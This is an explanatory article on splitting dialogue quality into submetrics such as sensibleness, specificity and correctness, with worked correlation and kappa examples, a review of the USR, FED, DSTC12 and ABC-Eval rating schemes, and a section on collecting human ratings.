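# Splitting dialogue quality into submetrics and predicting each one automatically

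## What dialogue submetrics are and how they are compared with human ratings

Dialogue evaluation measures how well a chatbot or assistant converses. The simplest method is to ask people to rate the overall quality of a reply or a whole conversation with a single score, for instance on a scale of 1 to 5. Many evaluators also ask about separate dimensions of quality, such as whether the reply makes sense, whether it is true, and whether it holds the user's interest. The score on one dimension is called a submetric. People produce human submetrics by answering questions about the reply, and a model computes predicted submetrics from the text. Researchers have proposed many competing lists of dimensions, but they test predictors in much the same way, by checking how closely the predicted scores follow human scores.

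### Five replies about an egg

Suppose a user asks a dialogue system how long to hard-boil an egg. Understandability is whether a reader can tell what the reply means, and sensibleness is whether it makes sense as a reply to the question. Specificity is whether it has some detail and isn't a reply that would fit almost any conversation. Factual correctness is whether its claims about the world are true.

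| Reply | Understandable | Sensible | Specific | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B "About forty minutes at a full boil" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C "It depends" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| D "My sister plays the cello" | yes | no | yes | cannot be judged |
| E "Minutes egg the ten boil about" | no | no | cannot be judged | cannot be judged |

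B is fluent and relevant but wrong by half an hour. C is true, since the size of the egg and the altitude matter, but the user learns nothing from it. D is well written but unrelated to the conversation, and some rating schemes would deny it credit for specificity because its detail has nothing to do with eggs. E has many of the right words, but their order makes it unreadable. Any of these four could receive an overall rating of 2 out of 5, and a developer who saw only that rating would not know whether to work on factual accuracy, evasiveness, use of context or basic grammar.

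A single rating can also be too coarse to separate systems. Amazon ran into this problem in the 2017 Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built bots for social conversation. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, in *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, found in five user studies that people gave several bots the same score out of 5 but had a clear order of preference among them. The standard for quality also depends on the system's purpose. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on evaluation methods for dialogue systems*, point out that correctness is the natural standard for a question-answering system but not necessarily suitable for a chatbot.

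### Why word overlap failed

For years researchers scored dialogue with automatic metrics from machine translation and summarization. BLEU counts how many of a reply's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference reply, usually one a person wrote, and penalizes short replies. METEOR also matches synonyms and word stems. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

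All three depend on good replies resembling the reference, but good replies in conversation often don't. If reply A is the reference and we count single words, the scrambled reply E shares three of its six words with A, the false reply B shares two of seven, and the good answer "Twelve should do" shares none. Counting pairs of words instead lowers E's score to zero, but B and the good answer also score zero.

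*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) measured how closely automatic metrics match human ratings. In the study, 25 volunteers from a computer science department rated replies from 1 to 5. They rated five replies to each of 20 conversations, once for Twitter chat and once for technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers then computed the correlation between each metric and the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs reached 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. METEOR reached 0.19 and 0.06, and ROUGE 0.12 and 0.05. Ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so disagreement among raters does not explain the metrics' low correlations. When the researchers removed punctuation and common function words, BLEU's correlation on Twitter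 fell from 0.36 to 0.20, which suggests that a good part of the match came from words with almost no content.

Overlap scores are also easy to game. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) gave the same answer every time, a string of the ten most common tokens in the dataset. This string of full stops and short words scored 3.6 points higher than a trained neural model on F-1, another overlap score.

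Word-overlap metrics can agree somewhat with human ratings when systems are weak, but they become less useful as systems improve. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) tested 23 automatic metrics on ten datasets. METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.39 on Topical-Chat, where relatively simple models had written the replies, but only 0.01 on replies from stronger systems in the DailyDialog data. They attribute the drop to the fact that word overlap can identify replies full of irrelevant words but helps little when all the replies are reasonable. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) describes a similar pattern in question answering, where ROUGE correctly gave bad answers low scores but also gave low scores to many good ones.

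### From PARADISE to reference-free metrics

The idea of building a quality score out of parts is older than any of this. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to evaluate spoken systems that do a task, such as finding a train. They measured task success with the kappa coefficient,

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the share of details (departure city, time and so on) that the dialogue got right and P(E) is the share that chance alone would get right. They then counted costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding, put everything on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and combined the parts:

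performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ).

Here N is the rescaling, each cᵢ is a cost, and α and the wᵢ are weights. The weights come from linear regression on users' satisfaction ratings, so users indirectly decide how much a repair matters compared with a missed train.

The paper's worked example uses invented data for 16 users and two train-timetable systems. System A succeeds more often (average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs 27 repair utterances per dialogue, compared with about 10 for system B. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repairs, and system B scores higher overall. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* uses real data from a spoken system called TOOT and reports that speech recognition contributed most to satisfaction, followed by task success and elapsed time.

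Walker and colleagues rightly warned against applying such weights to other systems. In an earlier version of their survey, *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), Deriu and colleagues note that a PARADISE model fitted to novices' conversations could not predict the scores of experienced users. A more basic limit is that open-ended chat has no task, so there is nothing for κ to measure.

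By 2020, pretrained language models had made it practical to score a reply against the conversation itself, without a reference reply (reference-free scoring). For USR, an early reference-free metric built from submetrics, Mehri and Eskenazi scored five dimensions of quality using models that had not been trained on quality ratings, then combined the scores by regression into an estimate of overall quality.

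### Turn level and dialogue level

A turn-level rating covers one response in its context, while a dialogue-level rating covers the whole conversation. The two can differ. For example, an assistant might ask about the egg's size, its temperature, the pan and the altitude before giving reply A on its fifth turn. Each question is sensible, so someone rating turn by turn would find little to fault, but someone rating the whole conversation might well be annoyed.

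How well an automatic metric correlates with human ratings also depends on whether it is used on single responses or whole conversations, so a correlation at one level is weak evidence about the other. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, a metric called GRADE had a correlation of 0.57 on single responses in one dataset but about −0.07, or almost none, on whole conversations in another. DynaEval, designed for whole conversations, did better on conversations (0.55) than on single responses (0.32) within the same dataset.

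### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The two usual measures of agreement between predicted and human scores are easy to calculate by hand. The example below uses invented figures for people's average overall ratings of the five egg replies and for an automatic predictor's scores, out of 10, for the same replies.

| Reply | Human rating | Distance from mean (3) | Predicted score | Distance from mean (7) | Product | Human rank | Predicted rank | Squared rank difference |
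|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | 9 | +2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 10 | +3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4 | +1 | 8 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1 | −2 | 1 | −6 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is the sum of the products, 17, divided by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together. Those sums are 10 and 50, so the result is 17/√500, or 0.76. Spearman correlation uses only the items' ranks. With five items and no ties, it is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences)/(5 × 24), which here is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

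Reply E contributes 12 of the 17 points in the Pearson sum. Without it, both correlations drop to 0.40. The predictor is good at detecting word salad and mediocre at everything else. A test set with plenty of word salad would therefore make it look better than it is.

A predictor's correlation with human ratings can be converted into the probability that it picks the reply people prefer from a random pair. If both sets of scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the Pearson correlation. (Spearman values give nearly the same answer.) The result is about 56% at a correlation of 0.2, which is hardly better than chance, 63% at 0.4, and 75% at 0.7. USR's correlation of 0.42 with overall quality on Topical-Chat therefore means that it picks the preferred reply about 64% of the time. The odds are worse when the two replies are similar in quality,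 as they usually are with good systems.

Disagreement between raters limits how high any predictor can score. In Mehri and Eskenazi's study, pairs of raters correlated at 0.72 on the overall quality of Topical-Chat replies, so a predictor at 0.7 would do about as well as one more rater. A correlation also doesn't show which mistakes a predictor makes. The invented predictor above orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, but both of its errors rank the false reply B too high, and those are the errors that matter to a cook.

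### Why averages over systems correlate so well

Researchers often want to rank systems, not replies. For a system-level correlation they average each system's scores over all its responses and correlate the averages. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the formulas in current use. With scores for m systems on n test items, the sample-level figure is the average of n correlations, each across the m outputs for one item, and the system-level figure is one correlation between two lists of m averages. (Yeh and colleagues pool all the responses for their turn-level figure.)

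A metric's correlation with human ratings can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated over systems or over single outputs. In machine translation, BLEU's correlation with human judgement is above 0.9 over systems and below 0.5 over single sentences, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). In dialogue, Yeh and colleagues found that the FlowScore metric had a correlation of 0.14 over single conversations and 0.90 over the 20 systems that took part in them.

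Most of the gap between system-level and conversation-level correlations can come from averaging. Suppose each human rating and each predicted score is the system's true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has six times the variance of true quality across systems. The correlation over single conversations is then 1/(1 + 6), or 0.14. FlowScore's test data had about 110 conversations per system, and averaging over them divides the noise variance by 110. This raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 6/110), or 0.95, even though the predictor is no better at judging a single conversation.

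A predictor can also look better than it is when only a few systems are compared. With two systems, the correlation can only be +1 or −1 unless there is a tie, and two of the datasets in Yeh and colleagues' comparison have only two systems. With four, a predictor that guesses at random gets the order right once in 24 tries. On PersonaChat, another set of conversations, the easily gamed F-1 score had a correlation of 0.12 to 0.14 with people's ratings of single responses, but 1.0 with their average ratings of four systems. USR also got 1.0 on the system averages, so that figure doesn't show which metric is better. One of the four systems was actually a person writing fresh replies, who averaged 4.8 out of 5 while the machines averaged 3.0 to 3.5. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that outliers like this can arbitrarily inflate Pearson correlation,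 and describes a simpler alternative, which is to count how often the metric picks the better of two systems.

Averaging many verdicts removes a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent language models judge 4,000 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous systems. Every judge had low agreement with the individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22, though each label was one user's vote, so some of the disagreement must be noise in the votes. When the verdicts were used to rank the nine systems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, but GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.22. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, and more data does not correct this. On 16 of 23 pairs of systems,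 its verdicts did not settle on the human choice at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts a pair, while the human votes settled on it for all 23.

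## Choosing and defining the dimensions

There is no standard list of dialogue dimensions. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots and found 21 differently worded dimensions, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Fluency was the most common, but the nine papers that used it rated it on four different scales, the shortest from 0 to 2 and the longest from 1 to 10. A score for coherence or correctness therefore means little unless readers know what question the raters were asked and which answers they could choose from.

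### Questions about a single response

The shortest scheme comes from Meena, a chatbot that Google presented in 2020. Raters decided whether each response was sensible and whether it was specific. *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Phy, Zhao and Aizawa, 2020) explains that a response that made no sense automatically scored zero for specificity, and that the overall score was the average of the two. For LaMDA in 2022, Google kept both questions and added one on whether the response was interesting. It also used separate ratings for safety and for groundedness, which is whether outside sources support the response's claims about the world.

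Mehri and Eskenazi wrote USR's five questions for Topical-Chat, where each response is supposed to draw on a given fact, so one question is about the use of that fact. Their larger scheme, FED (*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, 2020), has eight questions about single responses and ten about whole conversations.

Phy and colleagues arranged their scheme, USL-H, in three layers, with understandability at the bottom, then sensibleness, then likability. They assume that a response must be understandable before it can make sense, and must make sense before its other qualities count. Likability stands for whatever quality the task needs, and they used specificity in one version and empathy in another.

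| Scheme | Dimension | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Sensibleness | Whether the response makes sense given the context | no, yes |
| Meena | Specificity | Whether the response is specific to the context | no, yes |
| USR | Understandable | "Is the response understandable in the context of the history?" | 0–1 |
| USR | Natural | "Is the response naturally written?" | 1–3 |
| USR | Maintains context | "Does the response serve as a valid continuation of the conversation history?" | 1–3 |
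| USR | Interesting | "Is the response dull/interesting?" | 1–3 |
| USR | Uses knowledge | "how well does the response use the fact?" | 0–1 |
| USL-H | Understandability | "Is this response understandable?" | 0–1 |
| USL-H | Sensibleness | "Does this make sense to the context?" | 0–1 |
| USL-H | Specificity (as likability) | "Does it at least have some detail?" | 0–1 |
| FED | Interesting | "To the average person, is the response interesting?" | no, somewhat, yes |
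| FED | Engaging | "Is the response engaging?" | no, somewhat, yes |
| FED | Specific | "Is the response generic or specific to the conversation?" | no, somewhat, yes |
| FED | Relevant | "Is the response relevant to the conversation?" | no, somewhat, yes |
| FED | Correct | "Is the response correct or was there a misunderstanding of the conversation?" | no, somewhat, yes |
| FED | Semantically appropriate | "Is the response semantically appropriate?" | no, somewhat, yes |
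| FED | Understandable | "Is the response understandable?" | no, yes |
| FED | Fluent | "Is the response fluently written?" | no, somewhat, yes |

Raters also gave an overall score, from 1 to 5 in USR and FED and from 0 to 3 in USL-H. In FED they could answer "not applicable" if they wrote down a reason.

Even a plain word such as "interesting" needs a definition, because some people find football interesting and others don't. USR's instructions give generic agreement a 1, an opinion or thought a 2, and a very interesting response or an interesting fact a 3. FED's raters instead had to imagine what the average person would find interesting. USR's rule is easier to apply, but it comes close to measuring whether the response contains a fact.

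### Questions about a whole conversation

FED's other ten questions are about how the system behaved over the whole dialogue. Raters answered no, somewhat or yes to all of them except the one on consistency. For that question, Mehri and Eskenazi offered only no and yes, because a system either contradicts itself or doesn't.

| FED dimension | Wording |
|---|---|
| Coherent | "Throughout the dialog, is the system coherent and maintain a good conversation flow?" |
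| Error recovery | "Is the system able to recover from errors that it makes?" |
| Consistent | "Is the system consistent in the information it provides throughout the conversation?" |
| Diverse | "Is there diversity in the system responses?" |
| Topic depth | "Does the system discuss topics in depth?" |
| Likeable | "Does the system display a likeable personality?" |
| Understanding | "Does the system seem to understand the user?" |
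| Flexible | "Is the system flexible and adaptable to the user and their interests?" |
| Informative | "Is the system informative throughout the conversation?" |
| Inquisitive | "Is the system inquisitive throughout the conversation?" |

The dimensions of DSTC12, the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge, are more personal. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how undergraduates rated chatbots after talking to them for roughly 15 turns. The organisers followed *Back to Principles* (Zhang, Sedoc and Levina, 2024), which matched existing dimensions to theoretical concepts from linguistics and used clustering to pick the most representative ones. For comparison with the entries, the organisers also had a language model score the conversations, but the definitions in its prompt often differ from the questions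 the students answered.

| DSTC12 dimension | Wording for the students | Definition for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | "Do you think your conversational partner had genuine empathy?" | Shows understanding and compassion for the user's situation or emotions |
| Trust | Partner "seems trustworthy" | Seems trustworthy |
| Skill | Partner "seems skilled" | "competence in the subject matter, providing accurate and relevant information" |
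| Talent | Partner "seems talented" | "talent in the subject matter, providing accurate and relevant information" |
| Capability | Partner "seems capable" | Seems capable in interacting with the user |
| Relevance | "Responses address the given context or query well" | All responses are relevant given what came before |
| Non-repetition | "How repetitive was this chatbot?" | Avoids unnecessary repetition |
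| Proactivity | "Responses actively and appropriately move the conversation along different topics" | Anticipates user needs |
| Curiosity | "How much did the chatbot try to get to know you?" | Explores the topic further or encourages deeper discussion |
| Overall | "How was the conversation?" | Overall assessment of the chatbot |

If a chatbot asks ten questions about photosynthesis and none about the student, the student should give it a low score for curiosity, but a language model that follows its prompt should give it a high one. Mismatches like this lower the correlation between the two sets of scores, however good the model is. The direction of the scale can also confuse raters. A high score on "How repetitive was this chatbot?" means the chatbot was bad, but the name of the dimension suggests that a high score is good. Mendonça and colleagues suspect that some contestants scored certain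 dimensions the wrong way round.

### One word, several meanings

"Correct" is the word most likely to mislead. In FED it means that the system has not misunderstood the conversation, while in two of the papers Finch and Choi surveyed it means that the response is factually accurate. Reply B from the egg example, "About forty minutes at a full boil", is correct in FED's sense because the system has clearly understood the question, but it is false. "An egg has about six grams of protein" is true, but as an answer to the same question it shows a misunderstanding. None of the questions in FED, USR or USL-H is about whether a response is true, so a predictor that matches FED's "correct" ratings well does not check facts.

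FED includes both "understandable" and "understanding", which are also easy to confuse. "Understandable" is a turn-level property of the text, while "understanding" is how well the system appears to grasp the user over the whole dialogue. For example, the remark about protein is understandable but shows no understanding of the user.

"Consistency" usually means that a system doesn't contradict itself, but Finch and Choi found one paper that used it to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical.

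Different names can also refer to the same quality. Finch and Choi collected the definitions and instructions for the 21 names, grouped those that seemed to describe the same thing, and arrived at eight dimensions.

| Merged dimension | Names it replaces | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | fluency, readability, grammaticality, and consistency in one paper | No grammatical or semantic errors |
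| Relevance | relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic, sensibleness | On topic with the immediate dialogue history |
| Informativeness | informativeness, specificity, diversity | Unique information that fits this context and isn't generic |
| Emotional understanding | emotion, empathy | Grasps the user's emotional state and reacts appropriately |
| Engagingness | engagingness | Engages the user and serves the user's goals for the conversation |
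| Consistency | consistency in the other papers | Doesn't contradict what is known about the system |
| Proactivity | proactivity | Moves the conversation along different topics |
| Quality | quality, humanness | Overall quality and satisfaction |

They set aside the remaining two names, correctness and knowledge relevance, because these applied only to systems built to present facts.

The list is a useful source of definitions, and DSTC12 took its wording for proactivity from it. But Finch and Choi merged dimensions by comparing their definitions, without checking whether people rate them alike, and some mergers lose a distinction. For example, "Boil it for ten kilometres" is on topic but makes no sense. A rater who follows the definition of relevance would have to pass it, while Meena's raters would fail it for sensibleness. Similarly, a reply can use varied words (diversity) without saying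 anything specific.

### Turn level or dialogue level

Designers of a new scheme must first decide whether people will rate single responses or whole conversations. Turn-level ratings show a developer which response went wrong, but Finch and Choi point out that judging one response in a fixed context misses repetition, inconsistency and forgetting.

Rating single responses instead of whole conversations can reverse a ranking. The FED conversations came from Meena, from an older chatbot called Mitsuku, and from people who played the part of the system. On single responses, Meena averaged 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality and the people averaged 3.85. On whole conversations, Meena averaged 4.11 and the people averaged 4.60. Mehri and Eskenazi's explanation is that a weaker response may sometimes lead to a better conversation later. Raters also saw only three responses from each conversation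 when rating single responses, so they may have missed much of what made the human conversations good.

Dialogue-level ratings are a quick way to get an overall score, but they are poor for finding out what is wrong. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had people evaluate 400 conversations with four chatbots using several methods, including rating Finch and Choi's eight dimensions for each whole conversation and for each turn. Rating a whole conversation took a median of 2.8 minutes, against 19.9 minutes for rating every turn. But after one or two dialogue-level dimensions had been used to predict quality, the others added little, whereas the turn-level dimensions were more distinct.

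Raters can also label each turn while seeing the whole conversation history. They can then mark the exact message in which the chatbot contradicts something it said ten turns earlier.

### With or without context

USR and USL-H both include understandability as a dimension but define it differently. USR's raters judged it in the context of the conversation, with instructions that pronouns should make sense. In one example from the instructions, a speaker says "in my religion, there is no star. how about you" and the response is "yeah it was back in 1975". This response gets 0 for understandability because nobody can tell what "it" is. For USL-H, Phy and colleagues told their raters to ignore the context, and by that rule the response should get 1 because it is ordinary English.

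Specificity has the same ambiguity. Reply D from the egg example, "My sister plays the cello", counts as specific in USL-H but scores zero for specificity under Meena's rule.

Judging responses without context keeps the dimensions distinct. If a response fails on sensibleness but passes on understandability, a developer knows that the system can write clearly but isn't following the conversation. USR's instructions use the 1975 response as an example of both an unintelligible response and an unnatural one, so a single fault lowers the system's scores on two dimensions. The argument for including context is that users never read a message without it, and a reply like "The second one" is clear after a question about which train to take but baffling on its own.

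If a scheme already includes a question about sensibleness, it seems better to have raters judge understandability without context, since they will catch the misplaced pronoun when they rate sensibleness. Without that question, raters need to see the context.

### Grades or counted faults

In most schemes, raters judge how good a response is. For their ABC-Eval method, Finch and colleagues instead listed 16 behaviours and asked raters whether each one was present in each of the chatbot's turns. A chatbot's score for a behaviour is the share of its turns that show it. Ten of the behaviours are faults, and the other six are positive or neutral.

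| Subject | Faults | Other behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Uninterpretable: part or all of the meaning is hard to make out | |
| Manners | Antisocial: insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar | |
| The chatbot itself | | Preference info: states its preferences, wishes or values. Life info: tells of its life or experiences |
| Emotion | Lack of empathy: misreads someone's emotions or reacts badly to them | Empathetic: understands someone's emotions and reacts well |
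| Common sense | Commonsense contradiction: misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge | |
| Facts | Fact contradiction: invents or misstates encyclopedic or expert knowledge | Fact usage: uses such knowledge accurately |
| Memory | Self contradiction: contradicts its own earlier words. Partner contradiction: contradicts or misremembers the user's words. Redundant: repeats information inappropriately | |
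| Thread | Ignore: ignores what the user just said. Irrelevant: interrupts the topic with unrelated information | Follow-up: explores or asks about the previous turn. Topic switch: introduces a new topic |

Fault counts are easier to interpret than average ratings. Commonsense contradictions appeared in about 15–20% of the chatbots' responses, and each conversation had about 15 responses, so a user could expect two or three per conversation. An average relevance rating of 3.8 out of 5 doesn't show how often a user would encounter an irrelevant response. People also agreed more closely about most of the counted behaviours than about graded ratings.

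Counting also sometimes distinguished systems better than rating did. Four chatbots make six pairs, and the rate of self-contradiction differed significantly in five of them, while ratings of consistency differed in only two. Counting did not do better on relevance, where turn-by-turn ratings separated three pairs and the counts of ignored users and irrelevant remarks separated two each. With only four chatbots, a difference of one pair is very weak evidence.

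A count doesn't show how serious a fault is. Advice to boil an egg for forty minutes and advice to microwave it in its shell each count as one fault, but only the second could make the egg explode. A response such as "Okay" can also have none of the ten faults and still be dull. Counts suit events that either happen or don't, such as a contradiction, but qualities that come in degrees, such as interest, are better graded. A scheme can use both, and Finch and colleagues recommend rating each conversation overall and counting the behaviours that matter for the research.

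### General or specific to the task

A general list of dimensions lets researchers compare very different systems, but a list made for one task is more useful to people building for that task. For example, Phy and colleagues write that a chatbot that takes food orders has to be specific, while fluency matters more for one that teaches a language. Their metric, USL-H, is meant to offer both, with two fixed layers and one that developers can change.

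Bauer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 24352*, set out six components of an evaluation of conversational systems. The criteria come fourth, after the stakeholders' goals, the tasks to be studied and the users' characteristics. This order is sensible, but few of the schemes above followed it, and most began with lists from earlier papers.

A dimension also has to vary among the systems under test. In the USR data for Topical-Chat, raters could understand only 48–60% of the machine-written responses, so the question was useful. In the ABC-Eval study, less than 1% of responses were hard to interpret, so almost every answer to that question was the same. In FED, raters found 97% of Meena's sampled responses and 94% of the human ones understandable. When one of the two authors rated 100 conversations with their own chatbot on Finch and Choi's dimensions, emotional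 understanding averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 5 whether the conversation was good or bad. The team had not tried to build emotional understanding into the chatbot, so those ratings could not show whether it matters.

### Dimensions that people can hardly tell apart

DSTC12's questions on skill, talent and capability differ by one word. A student who has just asked a chatbot for help finding an apartment may have a view on whether it seemed skilled, but it is hard to see what would make it seem talented and not skilled. The language model's prompt defines skill and talent with the same phrase about accurate and relevant information. Mendonça and colleagues published no correlations among the students' ratings, so the evidence that the three dimensions overlap comes only from their wording. If the students did treat them as one, that one impression makes up three tenths of the average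 used to rank the challenge's contestants.

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *FineD-Eval*, show one way to deal with overlap. They took FED's dialogue-level ratings and computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of dimensions. The results ran from 0.38 to 0.88. They treated a correlation of 0.75 or more as strong and sorted the ten dimensions into six groups:

- coherence and understanding, which correlated at 0.83
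- likability, flexibility and informativeness (likability correlated at 0.82 with each of the other two)
- topic depth, diversity and informativeness (topic depth correlated at 0.80 with diversity and 0.84 with informativeness)
- consistency, inquisitiveness and error recovery, each in a group of its own.

Informativeness is in two groups, so the groups overlap. To choose what to predict, Zhang and colleagues looked for dimensions that correlated above 0.75 with the overall rating, that raters agreed on, and that applied to most conversations. They dropped consistency because raters did not agree on it enough, and error recovery because a quarter of its answers were "not applicable". They chose coherence, likability and topic depth.

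This is an improvement on choosing by intuition, but the correlations probably overstate the overlap. The FED conversations come from three sources, and humans scored highest on all ten dimensions, followed by Meena and then Mitsuku. Any two dimensions would correlate in such data, even if they were unrelated within each source. Calculating the correlations separately for each source would give a better measure of overlap.

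Preferring dimensions that track the overall rating also has a drawback, because it favours submetrics that repeat what the overall score already shows. This procedure removed consistency, which Finch and colleagues found to be substantially related to quality once they counted contradictions and repetition.

### Rubrics for assistants that use tools

Many assistants now look things up and carry out tasks, and the dimensions have changed accordingly. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, test agents on 2,620 problems, each with a vague opening request and two follow-ups. In one of them the user has heard that there's a big game coming up and wants to know when it is. The agent has to find out that the user means the Lakers, in Los Angeles, in October, and then choose among 48 functions of a basketball database, a search engine and a geographic database. A language model plays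 the user. Another language model scores the conversation on five aspects, each at one of five levels from 0 to 1:

- consistency: whether the assistant's claims fit the output of the tools
- relevance: whether its turns address the user's request
- efficiency: whether it is economical with tool calls and turns
- correctness: whether the final answer is factually right according to the tools
- adaptability: how it handles clarifications, corrections and vague requests.

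Of these, only relevance is also on DSTC12's list. The list omits understandability, interest and likability, and includes efficiency, which reintroduces the dialogue costs that PARADISE counted in 1997. Finch and Choi set correctness aside in 2020 as a concern of specialised systems, but it now has the largest weight in the total.

Correctness has also come to mean agreement with the tools' responses. These come from stored data where available, and otherwise a language model makes them up. If a simulated database returns an invented date for the Lakers game, an agent that repeats the date is correct by this rubric. That is reasonable in a test of whether agents use their tools faithfully, but it isn't factual correctness. Consistency and correctness also partly overlap, since a final answer that contradicts the tools should lose points for both.

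Gholami and colleagues judge task success separately from the five-aspect rubric, by marking whether each request was fully met, yes or no. The best of nine agents fully met 69.6% of the requests, but met all three in only 39.8% of the dialogues. The agents can rank very differently on the rubric and on task success, so a good rubric score doesn't guarantee that the agent did what the user asked.

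## Collecting human ratings for each dimension

A definition is only useful if different people apply it the same way. Researchers therefore write instructions with examples, try them on a small sample, revise them, train or screen the raters, collect the ratings and measure agreement, though few projects take all these steps.

### Instructions and pilots

For USR, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote a rule for every score and gave examples for most of them. They also told raters not to let the answer to one question influence the others. In one example, a speaker responds to a remark about free throws by agreeing and then saying that *Space Jam* is the top-earning basketball film. The response gets full marks for interest but 2 out of 3 for maintaining context because it shifts the topic.

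Six dialogue researchers rated the responses. Mehri and Eskenazi decided against crowd workers because the instructions were long and they wanted the raters to discuss a pilot together. They also wanted many ratings from each person to study individual tastes. In the pilot, each rater scored 30 responses. After discussing the results, the team revised the instructions and gave the question on context three possible answers instead of two. The researchers then rated 660 responses, and three people scored each one. The paper's acknowledgments list four people who helped with annotation, so the other two raters may have been Mehri and Eskenazi. Experts who have discussed the instructions will probably agree more than strangers would, so their agreement is weak evidence of how consistently ordinary readers would rate.

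The pilots for ABC-Eval are more informative because Finch and colleagues published the agreement for each round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, and about 0 is no better than chance). In the first round, students worked with four to nine labels at a time, which they said was too many to keep in mind, and alpha was only 0.18. For the second round, the team split the work into smaller tasks with one to four related labels each, and alpha rose to 0.49. Part of that rise came from having a larger share of graduate students in the second group. Among graduate students alone, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. Smaller tasks probably help, but the graduate figures come from only two conversations in the first round and six in the second.

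### Training and screening

Finch and colleagues then looked at the mistakes raters kept making. For each label, they listed cases that should count and cases that shouldn't, and they rewrote real conversations to include them. Each task had three of these practice conversations. After labelling one, trainees saw where their answers differed from the researchers' and why. The third conversation was also a test. To qualify, a rater could make at most one mistake when looking for antisocial or unintelligible responses, and at most two on each of the other six tasks.

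Four undergraduates tried the training in a third pilot. Alpha was 0.43 among all of them and 0.45 among those who passed. Finch and colleagues say the pilot was too small to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

To find annotators, the team offered the same five conversations to students, crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and professional annotators from the company SurgeHQ. After two weeks, only the professionals had finished. Too few students had taken part, and too few Mechanical Turk workers had passed the training. This doesn't prove that the professionals were more able, because they earned about $20 an hour and the other two groups earned about $10.

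Mehri and Eskenazi recruited FED's raters from Mechanical Turk and hid each chatbot's identity by replacing its name with "System". For each conversation, workers answered nine questions about each of three responses and then eleven about the whole conversation, for a total of 38. The researchers' main quality control was removing outlying ratings afterwards.

| | USR | FED | ABC-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
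| Raters | Six dialogue researchers | Mechanical Turk workers | A pool of 125 professional annotators |
| Material | 660 responses | 124 conversations, and three responses from each | 400 conversations, every chatbot turn |
| Questions | Six per response | Nine per response, eleven per conversation | 16 yes-or-no labels per turn, in eight tasks |
| Ratings per item | Three | Five | One, plus a second for 100 of the conversations |
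| Quality control | Pilot and group discussion | Removal of outliers | Pilots, practice conversations and a test |

USR and FED include several ratings of each item, which researchers can average to reduce noise. Finch and colleagues instead spent their budget on more conversations and more labels, and used the second set of ratings only to measure agreement.

### A kappa calculation

The share of items on which two raters agree is easy to understand but can mislead. If 95% of responses are understandable, two raters who always answer yes will agree perfectly, even if they read nothing. Cohen's kappa, which PARADISE used to measure task success, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

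In the invented example below, raters A and B judge whether responses are understandable, using 100 responses from a weak chatbot and 100 from a better one.

| | Both say yes | Both say no | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Same answer | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50.5% | 0.80 |
| Better chatbot | 88 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 87.0% | 0.23 |

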